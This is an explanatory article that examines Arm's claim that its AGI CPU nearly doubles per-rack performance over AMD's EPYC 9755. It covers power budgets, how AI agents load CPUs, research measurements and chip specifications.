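# Arm's claim that its AGI CPU nearly doubles the per-rack performance of AMD's EPYC 9755

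## What did Arm claim, and what does one need to know to read it?

The Arm AGI CPU is a processor for servers, the computers that fill data centres. Arm, a British company that designs processors, announced it in March 2026. It is meant for AI agents, programs in which an AI model plans a task and carries it out by repeatedly calling tools, running code and fetching data. It competes mainly with processors from AMD and Intel, which run most of the world's servers. In October 2026 Arm published a comparison of the AGI CPU with AMD's EPYC 9755, released in 2024.

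According to Arm, a rack (a cabinet of servers) full of AGI CPUs does about 1.99 times as much work as a rack full of EPYC 9755s. The figure is an average over seven workloads, which are test programs that imitate the work of agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *Arm AGI CPU crushes AMD in new agentic AI benchmark*, reported that each rack is limited to 24 kilowatts of power, enough for up to 23 of Arm's servers. Arm's lead per processor is much smaller, about 20% on average. Uko (2026), in *Arm claims AGI CPU delivers double the performance per rack of AMD*, called the rack performance "modeled", meaning that the 1.99 figure was calculated rather than measured on two full racks.

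Arm and Signal65, the testing firm whose report presents the comparison, had published the results by 15 October, probably around that year's summit of the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware. Arm (2026) linked to its announcement of the results in a post about the summit on that date. The two articles named above appeared on 19 October, and Arm held a press briefing on 22 October.

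### Cores, processors, servers and racks

A CPU, or central processing unit, is a computer's general-purpose processor. It runs the operating system, databases, web servers and other software. A server CPU contains many cores, each of which can work through its own list of instructions independently. The largest AGI CPU has 136 cores and the EPYC 9755 has 128. More cores let a processor do more things at once, but they don't make any single thing faster. Two processors with nearly the same number of cores can therefore differ a good deal in output, depending on how much work each core does per second and how quickly the memory supplies it with data.

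An accelerator is a chip designed for a narrower range of work than a CPU. In AI it is usually a GPU (graphics processor), and it does the huge amount of arithmetic needed to run a model. The CPU does much of the other work, such as starting the programs that an agent calls, looking things up in databases and keeping the accelerators supplied with work. Arm argues that a growing share of what agent systems do runs on the CPU, which is the commercial reason for the new chip. The October comparison is between CPUs and does not measure how fast an accelerator produces a model's answers.

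A server is one complete computer, with one or more CPUs, memory, storage, a network connection and a power supply. Data-centre servers are flat and slide into a rack, a steel cabinet roughly two metres tall. But "one server" is not a fixed amount of hardware. In *Announcing Arm AGI CPU* (March 2026), Awad, the head of Arm's cloud AI business, presented a design that puts two separate computers, each with its own AGI CPU, on a single sliding tray, or blade. Comparing server counts therefore requires checking how many processors each server contains.

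An instruction set is the collection of basic commands that a processor can carry out. A program translated into the commands of one set does not run directly on a processor built for another. AMD's and Intel's server processors use the x86 instruction set, while Arm's designs use Arm's own. According to 彦秋 (2026), in *用AGI CPU切入智能体AI基础设施，Arm押注“机架效率”的胜负手*, the market research firm TrendForce put x86 at nearly 90% of server CPUs in 2025 and Arm-based chips at just over 10%. The EPYC in Arm's comparison is therefore the kind of processor that most buyers already own.

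### Why count by the rack?

Watts measure how fast a machine uses energy, and a kilowatt (kW) is a thousand watts. An electric kettle draws around two kilowatts, so a 24 kW rack at its limit draws about as much as a dozen kettles running continuously.

Chip makers rate their processors by thermal design power (TDP), the heat in watts that the cooling must be able to remove. Because a processor turns practically all the electricity it draws into heat, TDP also roughly indicates its power consumption under heavy load. Arm's chip has a TDP of 300 W and AMD's has a TDP of 500 W. XPU.pub calculated that five Arm processors therefore fit in the same 1,500 W power budget as three EPYCs.

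It is only a rough idea, because the 300 W is a preset that the owner can change within a range, as Arm notes in its product brief, and the CPU is just one of the parts of a server that use power. Awad's launch post describes a rack of 30 blades, with 60 processors and 8,160 cores. At 300 W each, the processors account for 18 kW, but Awad allotted them a 36 kW rack. The other half has to cover memory, storage, networking, fans and power-supply losses, plus any reserve the designer leaves. Dividing a rack's power by the TDP therefore doesn't show how many servers it can support. The calculation needs a power figure for the whole server, and the result depends a good deal on where that figure comes from.

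A data centre can run out of power before it runs out of space, because its builders size the grid connection, transformers and cooling plant for a certain load, and enlarging any of these later is slow and expensive. The operator divides that load among the racks, so each rack has a power budget. Suppose a rack has slots for 40 servers and a budget of 24 kW. If each server needs 1 kW, the operator can install only 24, and 16 slots stay empty. If a different make of server is equally fast but needs only 0.6 kW, all 40 fit, and the rack does two-thirds more work.

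Most of Arm's advantage comes from fitting more servers within the rack's power limit. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Arm bemutatta uj AGI CPU-ját* (2026) gives the counts as 21 to 23 Arm servers against 13 from AMD. If the rack in the invented example had 40 kW instead of 24, both makes of server would fill all 40 slots and do the same work per rack, and only the electricity bill would differ. Performance per rack depends on the power limit and the number of slots as well as on the chip, so a ratio calculated for 24 kW may not hold for a rack with a different power limit.

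Arm presents the rack as the natural unit of comparison. The company told TechRadar that it had designed the chip around fixed limits on power, cooling and rack density rather than for peak benchmark scores. Ravi Malhotra, who directs solutions architecture for Arm's cloud AI business, argued at the October briefing that comparing individual CPUs leaves out energy efficiency, the cost and power draw of the servers, and how many of them a rack can hold. *智能体AI重写CPU考卷* (陶, 2026) takes the same view, arguing that power, cooling and floor space are fixed, so an operator needs to know how much useful work the system can sustain within them.

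That measure seems right for an operator whose building is short of power, but it is also the one that makes Arm's chip look best. A 20% lead over a two-year-old processor would have been much less impressive.

### A licensing company and an oddly named chip

Arm is new to selling processors. For more than 35 years it made its money by licensing designs to companies that built their own chips. Its licensees include Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Samsung and Intel, according to ITPro's *Arm’s new CPU represents a major shift for the AI data center*. Several of them already run data centres on chips based on Arm's designs. Awad lists Amazon's Graviton, Google's Axion, Microsoft's Cobalt and Nvidia's Vera as processors built on Neoverse, Arm's family of server designs, which also includes the AGI CPU. Arm developed the AGI CPU with Meta and is now seeking revenue from hardware as well, as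 The Stack observed at the launch. It now competes with some of its own customers, though the October figure concerns only AMD.

"AGI CPU" is a product name, like "EPYC", for a general-purpose CPU that runs ordinary server software. "AGI" usually stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI system that could do more or less any intellectual work a person can, but the chip is not such a system. On its product page, Arm describes it as a processor for "agentic AI" that manages accelerators and coordinates thousands of agents, and makes no claim about general intelligence. The name can cause confusion. In a statement for the launch, Andrew Feldman, who heads the accelerator company Cerebras, spoke of "AGI-class infrastructure", a phrase with no technical meaning.

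### From "more than 2x" to 1.99

When Arm launched the chip in March, before the October claim, Awad wrote that it could deliver "more than 2x the performance per rack compared to the latest x86 systems". A footnote to the post read "Based on estimates". According to a longer notice, the estimates were Arm's own and compared a full rack of AGI CPU servers with "comparable x86-based server configurations" running "industry-standard workloads".

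No outsider could check that, because Awad named neither the rival processor nor the workloads, and gave a power budget and a number of blades only for Arm's rack. He did explain why Arm's chip would do better. He argued that its high memory bandwidth (the amount of data the memory can deliver per second) keeps more of its cores productive under sustained load, whereas x86 cores slow one another down as they compete for shared resources. Each Arm core also gets more done, he said, and the two effects multiply. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish how large the advantage is. TechSpot remarked at the time that claims like these need a lot of third-party validation, and that Signal65 was already looking into it.

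The estimate remained Arm's claim for some months. Arm advertised "greater than 2x performance per rack" on an earlier version of its product page, again without naming a rival and with the footnote about estimates.

In October Arm supplied most of the missing details. It named the competing processor, listed seven workloads and stated the rack's power budget. Malhotra said Arm had published results for the individual components so that customers could judge which mattered to their own use. With these details, a sceptic who has the right hardware can at least start to challenge the claim.

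The October result doesn't confirm the March estimate, because the two are separate claims. The March claim covered "the latest x86 systems" in general, while the October one covers a single AMD model from 2024. The rack also changed, from 36 kW in the launch post to 24 kW. The October figure of 1.99 is slightly below the March estimate of more than 2, but that gap is too small to matter.

Arm's marketing does not yet fully reflect the change. On its current product page, Arm promises "up to 2x" the performance per rack of "AMD EPYC Turin". Turin is AMD's code name for a generation of processors that includes the 9755. "Up to" is also an odd fit, because 1.99 is an average, not a maximum. 陶 reports that the averages for different kinds of workload run from 1.7 to 2.2. In the FAQ further down the page, Arm still promises "more than 2x performance per rack compared to x86 systems". The footnote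 to that sentence used to read "Based on estimates". It now refers to results that Signal65 tested and validated "in collaboration with Arm", which average 1.99 against one AMD processor.

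## What work do AI agents give to a CPU?

When a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, the request goes to an AI model running on an accelerator. The model only produces text, so it can't open a file or run a test by itself. Ordinary software on a CPU carries out those steps, and work alternates between the model and the CPU until the bug is fixed.

### One repair, step by step

The CPU first creates a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent's code can run without damaging anything else. This is usually a container, a package with its own file system, the faulty program and the libraries it needs. The CPU then builds the first prompt from the programmer's request and a description of the available tools, and sends it to the accelerator.

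In the loop described in *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a structured request that names a tool and its settings, such as an instruction to run the program's tests. The agent's framework, a normal program on the CPU, reads the request and starts a process inside the sandbox to search files, compile code or run tests. The framework then returns the output to the model. If two tests still fail, for example, the model may rewrite the code. *TraceLab* (2026) defines a step as one call to the model and the tool calls it leads to. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding tasks took between 7 and 37 such rounds on average, depending on the benchmark.

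The accelerator has nothing to do for this agent while the CPU sets up the sandbox or during any of the tool calls, because the model's next action depends on the output. 郑 reports in *GPU被CPU拖慢？* that Malhotra used the same example at Arm's October briefing and said the more expensive GPU sits idle if the CPU is too slow at building and testing.

That is true of an accelerator that serves a single agent, but one in a data centre normally serves many and can work on another request in the meantime. The waiting agent can still take up memory, though. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that one session of the coding agent Claude Code could occupy up to 11 GB of GPU memory with stored intermediate results, which save the model from reprocessing the whole conversation at every step. A slow CPU therefore does the most harm when so many agents are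 waiting for their tools that the accelerator runs short of requests or memory.

Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on 144 repair tasks with two different models. The median task took about eight minutes. The model accounted for 40–45% of that time, tool calls for 13–24%, and start-up for the remaining 31–48%. Start-up was slow mostly because the container software had to adjust file ownership throughout disk images of several gigabytes. An operator could presumably avoid much of that delay by keeping sandboxes ready. Running tests took the largest share of the agents' shell-command time, 73% with one model and 45% with the other.

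### Where the 90.6% comes from

Arm has used a much larger number. *The agentic inflection point* (Bhattacharjee, 2026), a post on Arm's website, displays "90.6%" above the words "Agentic latency from CPU ops" and credits Georgia Tech. Latency is the time from a request to its answer. The post does not mention that 90.6% is a maximum, and it cites a TechSpot article instead of the study itself.

In *A CPU-Centric Perspective on Agentic AI* (2025), Raj, Wang and Krishna timed the parts of five workloads on a machine with a 48-core Intel server CPU and an Nvidia B200, a high-end GPU. Raj and Krishna are at Georgia Tech and Wang is at Intel, where Raj did the work as an intern. Intel sells server CPUs, so it had a commercial interest in the subject.

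| Workload | What the tools did | Time the tools took |
|---|---|---|
| Haystack | Searched 305 GB of web text for passages relevant to a question | 6.0–8.0 s, or 84.5–90.6% of the total |
| SWE-Agent | Ran shell commands and Python code for programming tasks | 43.8%, 64.7% and 78.7% on three benchmarks |
| LangChain | Searched the web and summarised the pages | Up to 4.2 s for searching and 3.5 s for summarising; either could exceed half the total |
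| ChemCrow | Searched for and read chemistry papers | 4.0–10.1 s, in runs of 12.6–18.8 s |
| Toolformer | Sent calculations to the WolframAlpha service | 1.4–1.7 s, against about 1 s for the model's first pass |

The 90.6% is the top of the range for Haystack, and the set-up largely explains it. The search was exact, meaning that the CPU compared the question with every passage. Raj and colleagues chose exact search because earlier research had found that it led to more accurate answers, and they ran it on the CPU because the text was far too big for the GPU's memory. The model then needed less than half a second to answer. Haystack, as they tested it, is also hardly an agent, because a fixed program retrieves passages once and passes them to the model, which never decides what to do next.

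SWE-Agent is much closer to the coding agent described above. Its 44–79% is still a large share, and would have made a respectable headline.

These figures also don't measure only CPU work, because the category "tool processing on CPUs" includes time spent waiting for remote computers. WolframAlpha, for instance, does its calculations on its own servers, so a faster local CPU would not speed them up. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that Toolformer and ChemCrow involve a lot of external processing.

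The study's tests with many simultaneous requests are better evidence for Arm's general argument. When the team raised the number of LangChain requests from 64 to 128, the average time for a summary rose from 2.9 to 6.3 seconds, because there were more processes than the cores could run at once. On a second machine, the CPU's share of the energy used above idle rose from 20% with one request to 44% with 128. In a revised version of the study, on different hardware again, that share ranged from about 11% for Toolformer to 61% for Haystack. For a data centre that is short of power, these energy shares are probably more relevant than the 90.6%.

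### Measurements from 2026

Newer studies give very different percentages. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics*, found that the model took 71–98% of the running time, leaving at most 29% for tools. One of the team, Souvik Kundu, also worked on the revised version of the Georgia Tech study, so this is not simply a disagreement between rival research groups.

Choi and colleagues separated the time spent waiting for web services from the time spent running tools locally. Local tools took 62% of the time in answering questions from a document collection, 39% in coding and 10.5% in web search. Waiting for web services took another 49% of the time in web search. This division is more useful to someone buying a CPU, because a better CPU shortens only the local part.

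Chang and colleagues tested ten applications. In five of them, tools and their environments took about as much time as the model or more. An agent that operated a desktop computer spent over 70% of its time in the sandbox, and one that ran machine-learning experiments spent 90% of its time on them. Even within one application, Claude Code, the model took up to 90% of the time on some kinds of request and tools took up to 84% on others.

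The percentages also depend on the model's speed. If a task needs 30 seconds of CPU work and 70 seconds of model time, the CPU's share is 30%. If the model runs twice as fast, the share rises to 46%, although the CPU does the same work. Chang and colleagues saw the reverse in a research agent. When they switched to a slower model for writing and summarising, the model replaced document processing as the part that took the most time. No single percentage can describe agents in general, and Arm's 90.6% is especially unrepresentative.

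Even when an agent waits a long time for its tools, they may keep only about one core busy. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that tool calls used an average of about 1.3 cores in SWE-agent and 1.0 in LangGraph, another agent framework. The CPU has little to do between calls. Over whole tasks, the agents that Zheng and colleagues measured used an average of 8–13% of one core.

In that experiment, memory limited the number of agents more than the CPU did. An agent's tests could briefly need 2–4 GB, so if each agent reserved its peak, a machine with 128 GB could hold only 32 to 64 agents. The CPU would then be less than 36% busy, so a faster one would have added little. However, the machine was a 24-core desktop. A server with more memory per core would have room for more agents per core, so CPU speed would matter more.

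Real users add more idle time. In one day's records of 35,037 sessions with a commercial coding agent, Chang and colleagues found that the median session was active for only 20% of its duration. The rest was spent waiting, for example for a person to approve an action, while the session's sandbox stayed in place.

### Fast cores or many cores?

Malhotra distinguished two kinds of demand at the briefing, 彦秋 reported. Compiling and testing software takes a long time, so how fast the CPU serves a single agent matters. Customer support and personal assistants mostly need huge numbers of short operations, such as looking up an order or a calendar entry, so the total number of operations per second matters more than the speed of each one. According to 郑, Malhotra added that performance per rack matters most, and the AGI CPU is strongest, in support, supply-chain management and personal assistants.

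*CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (Adiletta, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Brown University that gives some support to the point about coding. The researchers recorded a model's replies during coding tasks and replayed them, so that the CPU did identical work in every run, then changed one property of the CPU at a time. For one agent, raising the core clock speed from 2.5 to 5.5 GHz made the median task 1.15 times as fast. Giving that agent four cores instead of one made it at most 1.05 times as fast, and doubling the memory speed changed the result by about 1%.

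So faster cores helped more than extra ones, but the gain was small given that the clock speed had more than doubled. When eight agents ran at once, each on its own core, the same increase in clock speed had a larger effect, making tasks 1.34 times as fast.

The eight agents also slowed one another down. Each had its own core but ran at about 83% of the speed of an agent working alone at the same clock speed, because the cores share a cache and a path to memory. This fits Awad's argument that competition for shared resources slows cores under load. But the team tested only an Intel desktop processor on one coding benchmark, so the size of the effect on Arm's or AMD's server chips is unknown.

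Coding tasks don't always depend on single-core speed either. Chang and colleagues picked tasks with heavy code execution and gave each sandbox between 8 and 96 cores. Time in the sandbox fell as they added cores, until the model became the bottleneck. A large build can compile many files in parallel, but a chain of small commands can't be split up this way. Searching documents also seems to benefit from more cores. Adiletta and colleagues cite a test in which Choi and colleagues cut latency 13-fold by going from two cores to eight. That is more than the fourfold increase in cores would explain, perhaps because requests had been queueing when there were only two.

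An operator who packs more agents onto a processor gets more total work from it, but each user may wait longer. When eight sandboxes shared 128 cores freely, Chang and colleagues measured an average of 66 seconds per task, compared with 54 seconds when each had 16 cores reserved. A count of agents per CPU therefore means little without a limit on response time. Malhotra accepted that operators have to weigh throughput against the response times they have promised their customers.

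### How many CPUs will agents need?

At the launch in March, Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, estimated that AI data centres now have 30 million CPU cores per gigawatt of power, and forecast that agents would raise that to at least 120 million. He reasoned that agents will send requests to models at more than 15 times the rate of people using chatbots. The Next Platform's *Arm Comes Full Circle With Homegrown, AI-Tuned Server CPU* converts his figures to roughly 300,000 CPUs per gigawatt now and well over a million later, alongside 500,000 to 600,000 accelerators. Haas has an interest in a high number, since Arm has told investors that the AGI CPU could bring in $15 billion in revenue by 2031. Bhattacharjee repeats the forecast of fourfold growth in CPU demand, citing only Haas.

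TrendForce, which doesn't sell processors, also expects a large increase in the number of CPUs per accelerator. According to 彦秋, it forecasts a move from one CPU for every eight accelerators towards one for every two, or even one for each.

The two forecasts agree on the direction but not on the starting point. Haas's figure for today, as The Next Platform converted it, is already about one CPU for every two accelerators, the ratio TrendForce expects the market to move towards. They probably differ because TrendForce compares chips inside the same server, while Haas counted all the cores in a data centre. In the agent systems Malhotra describes, the model runs in racks that contain both accelerators and CPUs, while much of the tool work runs on separate servers that contain only CPUs. An increase in one ratio could therefore mean only that work had moved from one kind of server to the other.

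Some operators already have far more CPUs per GPU than either forecast implies. *SwarmX* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a working cluster for agents with several million CPU cores and nearly a thousand GPUs. At 100 cores per processor, that is at least twenty CPUs for each GPU. This cluster shows how much the ratio depends on what an operator runs, though it can't establish an industry average.

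If the 120 million CPU cores in Haas's forecast were Arm's, rated at 300 W for 136 cores, the processors alone would need about 265 megawatts, more than a quarter of the gigawatt. With the EPYC 9755, at 500 W for 128 cores, they would need about 470 megawatts. A data centre with that many CPU cores could power fewer accelerators.

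## How do the Arm AGI CPU and the EPYC 9755 differ?

The two processors have almost the same number of cores. Arm's has faster memory and a much lower power rating, while AMD's has more cache and can run two threads (streams of instructions) per core at once. The Arm figures in the table come from Arm's product brief and from its August 2026 talk at Hot Chips, a yearly conference on processor design, as reported in ServeTheHome's *Arm’s AGI Data Center CPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The AMD figures come from AMD's data sheet and its paper on multithreading, *No Compromise* (2025).

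| | Arm AGI CPU, 136-core model | AMD EPYC 9755 |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | 136 Neoverse V3 | 128 Zen 5 |
| Threads | 136 | 256 |
| Normal clock speed | 3.2 GHz on all cores | 2.7 GHz base |
| Highest clock speed | 3.5 GHz | 4.1 GHz |
| Private (L2) cache | 2 MB per core | 1 MB per core |
| Shared cache | 128 MB | 512 MB |
| Memory | 12 channels of DDR5-8800 | 12 channels of DDR5-6400 |
| Peak memory bandwidth | 845 GB/s (6.2 GB/s per core) | 614 GB/s (4.8 GB/s per core) |
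| PCIe connections | 96 lanes, sixth generation | 128 lanes, fifth generation |
| Manufacturing process | TSMC N3P (3 nm class) | 3 nm/4 nm for the Zen 5 family |
| TDP | 300 W (2.2 W per core) | 500 W (3.9 W per core) |

Some of these numbers differ from widely published ones. Arm advertises clock speeds of up to 3.7 GHz, but only its 64-core model reaches that. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) lists up to 272 MB of system-level cache for the Arm chip, but that is the combined size of its 136 private 2 MB caches. The shared cache is a separate 128 MB. xpu.pub's *Arm Chips Are Back, and This Time They Mean Business* lists 512 MB of L3 cache per core for the EPYC, but that is the total for the whole processor.

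### How the chips are put together

Both companies build their processors from several pieces of silicon, or chiplets, because a manufacturing defect then spoils a smaller piece. Arm uses two, each with 70 cores, its own memory controllers and its own connections to the rest of the server. That makes 140 cores, and Arm disables four of them, as Notebookcheck explains, so that it can still sell processors with a few faulty ones. (ServeTheHome mentions 144 cores at one point, which doesn't fit its own count of 70 per chiplet.)

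AMD puts the cores on some chiplets and the memory controllers and other connections on another, so a core's request for data from memory has to cross between chiplets, which adds delay. Tom's Hardware suggests that Arm's layout avoids this delay and could help with some agent work, where programs often need one small piece of data before they can find the next.

Arm puts its memory latency at under 100 nanoseconds. According to The Next Platform, Arm's claim at the March launch covered any core and any memory attached to the processor. Notebookcheck's account of the Hot Chips talk gives the figure only for local memory, meaning the half attached to the core's own chiplet. Data from the other half has to cross the link between the chiplets, which should add some delay. The link shouldn't be a bottleneck, because it carries 1 TB/s in each direction, more than the memory can supply. These figures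 don't measure how much time Arm's layout saves compared with AMD's.

### Why clock speed doesn't settle it

A core's speed is its clock rate (billions of ticks per second) multiplied by the work it does per tick. The table gives the clock rates but not the work per tick, and even the clock rates are hard to compare.

The EPYC 9755's 4.1 GHz is the most that any single core can reach. Its 2.7 GHz is a base speed, which the processor can exceed when power and temperature allow. The EPYC 9745, another 128-core model from the same generation, has a base speed of 2.4 GHz, but AMD lists 3.45 GHz for it with all cores boosted. The 9755 probably also runs well above its base speed much of the time, so comparing Arm's 3.2 GHz with AMD's 2.7 GHz is unfair to AMD.

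The comparison depends heavily on the EPYC's clock speed. If both kinds of core did the same work per clock cycle, the AGI CPU's 136 cores at 3.2 GHz would do 26% more work than the EPYC's 128 cores at 2.7 GHz. If the EPYC sustained 3.4 GHz instead, the two processors would do the same amount.

Work per tick is harder to compare. Arm's Neoverse V3 core can start up to ten instructions per tick, according to Tom's Hardware, while Zen 5 can start up to eight, according to AMD. But Zen 5 can keep 448 instructions in progress, compared with a little over 384 for Arm's core, so it has more instructions to choose from when some are waiting for data. Ordinary programs rarely reach these limits. According to xpu.pub, the previous generations of the two designs did similar work per tick on average but differed on specific workloads.

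When doing arithmetic on a long list of numbers, an EPYC core can process more of them at once than an Arm core can. It can process 512 bits, or sixteen 32-bit numbers, in one operation. Each Arm core has two 128-bit units, which handle four such numbers each. This could help the EPYC when an agent searches a large collection by similarity or runs a small AI model on the CPU. It should matter much less when the agent compiles a program or looks up an order.

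### Cache and memory

A 100-nanosecond read from main memory takes 320 clock cycles on a core running at 3.2 GHz. To avoid that wait, processors keep recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories on the processor itself. Arm's private caches take 10 cycles to respond, according to Digital Citizen's *Arm AGI CPU Packs 136 Neoverse V3 Cores*.

Each Arm core has 2 MB of private cache, twice as much as an AMD core. The EPYC has more shared cache, with 4 MB per core against just under 1 MB on the Arm chip. In total, the EPYC has 5 MB per core and the Arm chip about 3 MB. A tool whose code and data fit into 2 MB should do well on Arm's chip. A database whose most frequently used records take up 300 MB would fit into AMD's shared cache but not into Arm's, so it might run better on the EPYC.

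When the data isn't in a cache, the memory's bandwidth limits how much all the cores together can fetch. The number after "DDR5" is the number of transfers per second in millions, and a channel moves 8 bytes per transfer. The peak bandwidth is therefore:

- Arm: 12 channels × 8 bytes × 8.8 billion = 844.8 GB/s, or 6.2 GB/s for each of 136 cores
- AMD: 12 channels × 8 bytes × 6.4 billion = 614.4 GB/s, or 4.8 GB/s for each of 128 cores

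(An earlier version of Supermicro's *CPU Information* gives 576 GB/s for the EPYC, because it rates the memory at DDR5-6000.)

Arm's processor has 29% more bandwidth per core only with the fastest memory, DDR5-8800, which had yet to reach the market in late August, according to Tom's Hardware. ServeTheHome also reports that memory speed falls to DDR5-6400 with two modules per channel. An operator might well want two, since each sandbox needs its own memory. The Arm processor would then have 614 GB/s, the same as an EPYC with one module per channel, but spread over more cores, at 4.5 GB/s per core. The EPYC may also slow down with two modules per channel, because AMD's rating is for one.

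How much an agent gains from memory bandwidth depends on the tools it uses. Faster memory made almost no difference in the coding experiment by Adiletta and colleagues. Searching a large collection of documents moves far more data, and so does keeping all of a processor's cores busy.

The PCIe lanes connect the processor to accelerators, network cards and storage. A sixth-generation lane carries twice as much data as a fifth-generation one, so Arm's 96 lanes can move 50% more than AMD's 128. The extra bandwidth is most useful when the CPU shares a server with several accelerators, and a server that only runs sandboxes is less likely to need it.

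### One thread or two

Even with good caches, a core spends a lot of time waiting for data. Simultaneous multithreading (SMT) lets it work on a second thread in the meantime. The operating system treats each EPYC core as two, so the 128-core processor has 256 threads. But the two threads on each core have to share one set of execution units.

Suppose a core does 100 units of work per second with one thread, and two threads sharing it do 70 units each. Total output rises 40%, to 140 units per second, but each task takes 43% longer. Which is better depends on whether an operator cares more about the number of tasks completed or the wait for each.

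AMD claims that SMT often raises performance by 30–50% and that the extra circuitry takes up less than 5% of a core's area. AMD draws partly on tests by Michael Larabel, who runs the hardware site Phoronix. In *Exploring The Zen 5 SMT Performance With The AMD EPYC 9755*, Larabel (2024) ran more than 170 benchmarks on this processor with SMT on and off. AMD charts his results for databases, cryptography and compression, where the gains were large, and concedes that some scientific programs do better with a core to themselves. It also quotes Larabel's finding that SMT made no overall difference to the processor's power consumption, which matters to operators whose racks are limited by power.

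Arm argues that leaving out SMT makes performance more predictable. It promises "deterministic performance under sustained load" because every thread has its own core. An agent's speed then doesn't depend on another thread running on the same core, although the cores still share memory.

Security is another reason. Two threads on one core share hardware that can leak information, so a malicious program on one thread may be able to infer the other's data from small differences in timing. AMD acknowledges that this makes SMT a tempting target and says the industry has dealt with the known attacks through firmware updates and design changes. The risk seems more relevant to agents than to most software, since a data centre may run code that an AI model has just written for one customer next to another customer's code.

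However, EPYC owners can switch SMT off, while the AGI CPU doesn't offer it. StorageReview's *AMD EPYC 9754S Review*, about an older AMD processor, recommends considering switching it off for single-threaded programs, heavy computation and work where delay is critical. Doing so gives up the extra throughput SMT provides.

Thread counts are a poor guide to speed, but AMD uses them in its marketing. AMD's *Five ways the CPU is driving agentic AI* says that a CPU with more cores and threads can support more agents. In a footnote to *The Agentic Era Runs on a CPU Foundation*, AMD estimates agents per watt from published core counts and power ratings, counting two threads for each SMT core. This method doesn't require running any agents, and it would favour the EPYC 9755, which has 0.51 threads per watt of TDP to Arm's 0.45. Counting cores instead would favour Arm, which still has 0.45 per watt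 to the EPYC's 0.26.

At the launch, Arm showed a chart of performance per thread, a measure that favours its own chip. The Next Platform read the chart as showing the AGI CPU to be about 1.3 times as fast as an unnamed x86 processor. Switching SMT on lowers an x86 chip's performance per thread, even when its total output goes up.

The practical difference may be modest for coding agents. 陶 reports that Malhotra said one or two agents per core may be enough for such work, because response times could slip with more. Two agents can run at the same moment on an EPYC core, whereas the operating system has to switch between them on an Arm core. But the coding agents that Zheng and colleagues measured left a core mostly idle, so two of them would often not need it at the same time.

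### Where the lower power comes from

Dividing TDP by the number of cores gives 2.2 watts per core for the AGI CPU, about 44% less than the EPYC 9755's 3.9. Both figures are approximate. xpu.pub calls TDP a "fuzzy concept" and notes that the AGI CPU's peak power could be above 300 W.

Most of the power in a busy processor goes into switching transistors on and off. Engineers approximate it as

P ≈ a × C × V² × f

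where f is the clock speed, V is the voltage, C is the capacitance (roughly, how much charge the circuits take to switch) and a is the share of the circuits that switch on each tick.

A newer manufacturing process makes transistors smaller, which lowers C and usually allows a lower V. Arm's chip uses N3P, one of TSMC's 3 nm processes. Technical City's *EPYC 9755* lists AMD's as a 4 nm chip, an older generation. Lowering the clock speed, f, also allows a lower V, because slower circuits can work at a lower voltage. Cutting both by 10% reduces power by about 27%, since 0.9³ is about 0.73. ServeTheHome reports that Arm chose not to use chip area for higher clock speeds, for the sake of efficiency. A simpler core also uses less power because it has fewer circuits to switch. Arm's narrower arithmetic units and lack of SMT should both help, though AMD's figures suggest that leaving out SMT helps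 very little.

Arm's processor differs from AMD's in all these respects, so the specifications can't show how much of the 44% comes from each. To isolate the effect of the manufacturing process, for instance, somebody would have to build the same core on both processes and run both versions at the same clock speed.

Other processors do show that the instruction set isn't the main explanation:

| Processor | Instruction set | Cores | TDP | Watts per core |
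|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm AGI CPU, 136-core model | Arm | 136 | 300 W | 2.2 |
| Intel Xeon 6 "Sierra Forest" | x86 | 144 | 330 W | 2.3 |
| AMD EPYC 9745, lowest setting | x86 | 128 | 320 W | 2.5 |
| AMD EPYC 9745, default | x86 | 128 | 400 W | 3.1 |
| AMD EPYC 9755 | x86 | 128 | 500 W | 3.9 |
| Arm AGI CPU, 64-core model | Arm | 64 | 300 W | 4.7 |

The Intel chip, whose figures come from The Next Platform, uses small, efficient cores at 2.2 GHz and almost matches Arm's power per core. The EPYC 9745 uses a compact version of the Zen 5 core and has half the shared cache of the 9755. Arm's own 64-core model is rated for more watts per core than the EPYC 9755. Watts per core partly reflect a chip's design goals, and AMD built the 9755 for speed, so it is easy to beat on this measure. The measure also leaves out how much work each core does.

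### Do x86 cores slow down under load?

Awad claimed in March that "x86 CPUs degrade as cores contend under sustained load". This can happen, but x86 isn't the cause. Cores on any processor, including the AGI CPU, compete when together they need more data than the memory can deliver. According to ServeTheHome, Arm gave the AGI CPU a system for dividing up shared resources, partly to stop some programs from taking resources that others need.

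Arm's extra bandwidth lets each core use more data before memory slows it down. If every core needs 4 GB/s, neither processor runs short. At 5.5 GB/s per core, the EPYC's cores need 704 GB/s but can get only 614, so they run at about 87% of full speed, while Arm's cores get the 748 GB/s they need. With still heavier demand, both processors slow down, and Arm's greatest possible lead from bandwidth alone is 845 to 614, or about 38%. The actual lead would often be smaller, because the EPYC's larger cache saves some trips to memory. AMD's newer EPYC 9756, also an x86 processor, has at least 1,024 GB/s for its 128 cores, according to AMD. That is at least 8 GB/s per core, more than Arm's 136-core model has.

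Arm has published some evidence in *How the Arm AGI CPU supports the most demanding agentic AI workloads at scale*. Arm says that in a video-processing demonstration, an x86 rack stayed stable only up to 50% allocation, while the Arm rack stayed stable up to 90%. Arm doesn't name the x86 processor or describe its memory. SMT also offers a simpler explanation than memory. With SMT on, half of an x86 processor's threads are enough to give every core one thread. Beyond 50%, threads have to share cores, so each thread slows down even if there is plenty of memory bandwidth. If Arm counted allocation in threads, that alone could account for much of the result.

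A second demonstration in the same post supports the claim less well. An x86 server handled 256 video streams before its performance began to degrade, and the AGI CPU server also handled 256. The 55% increase in streams per rack that Arm reports came from fitting more servers into the same power budget.

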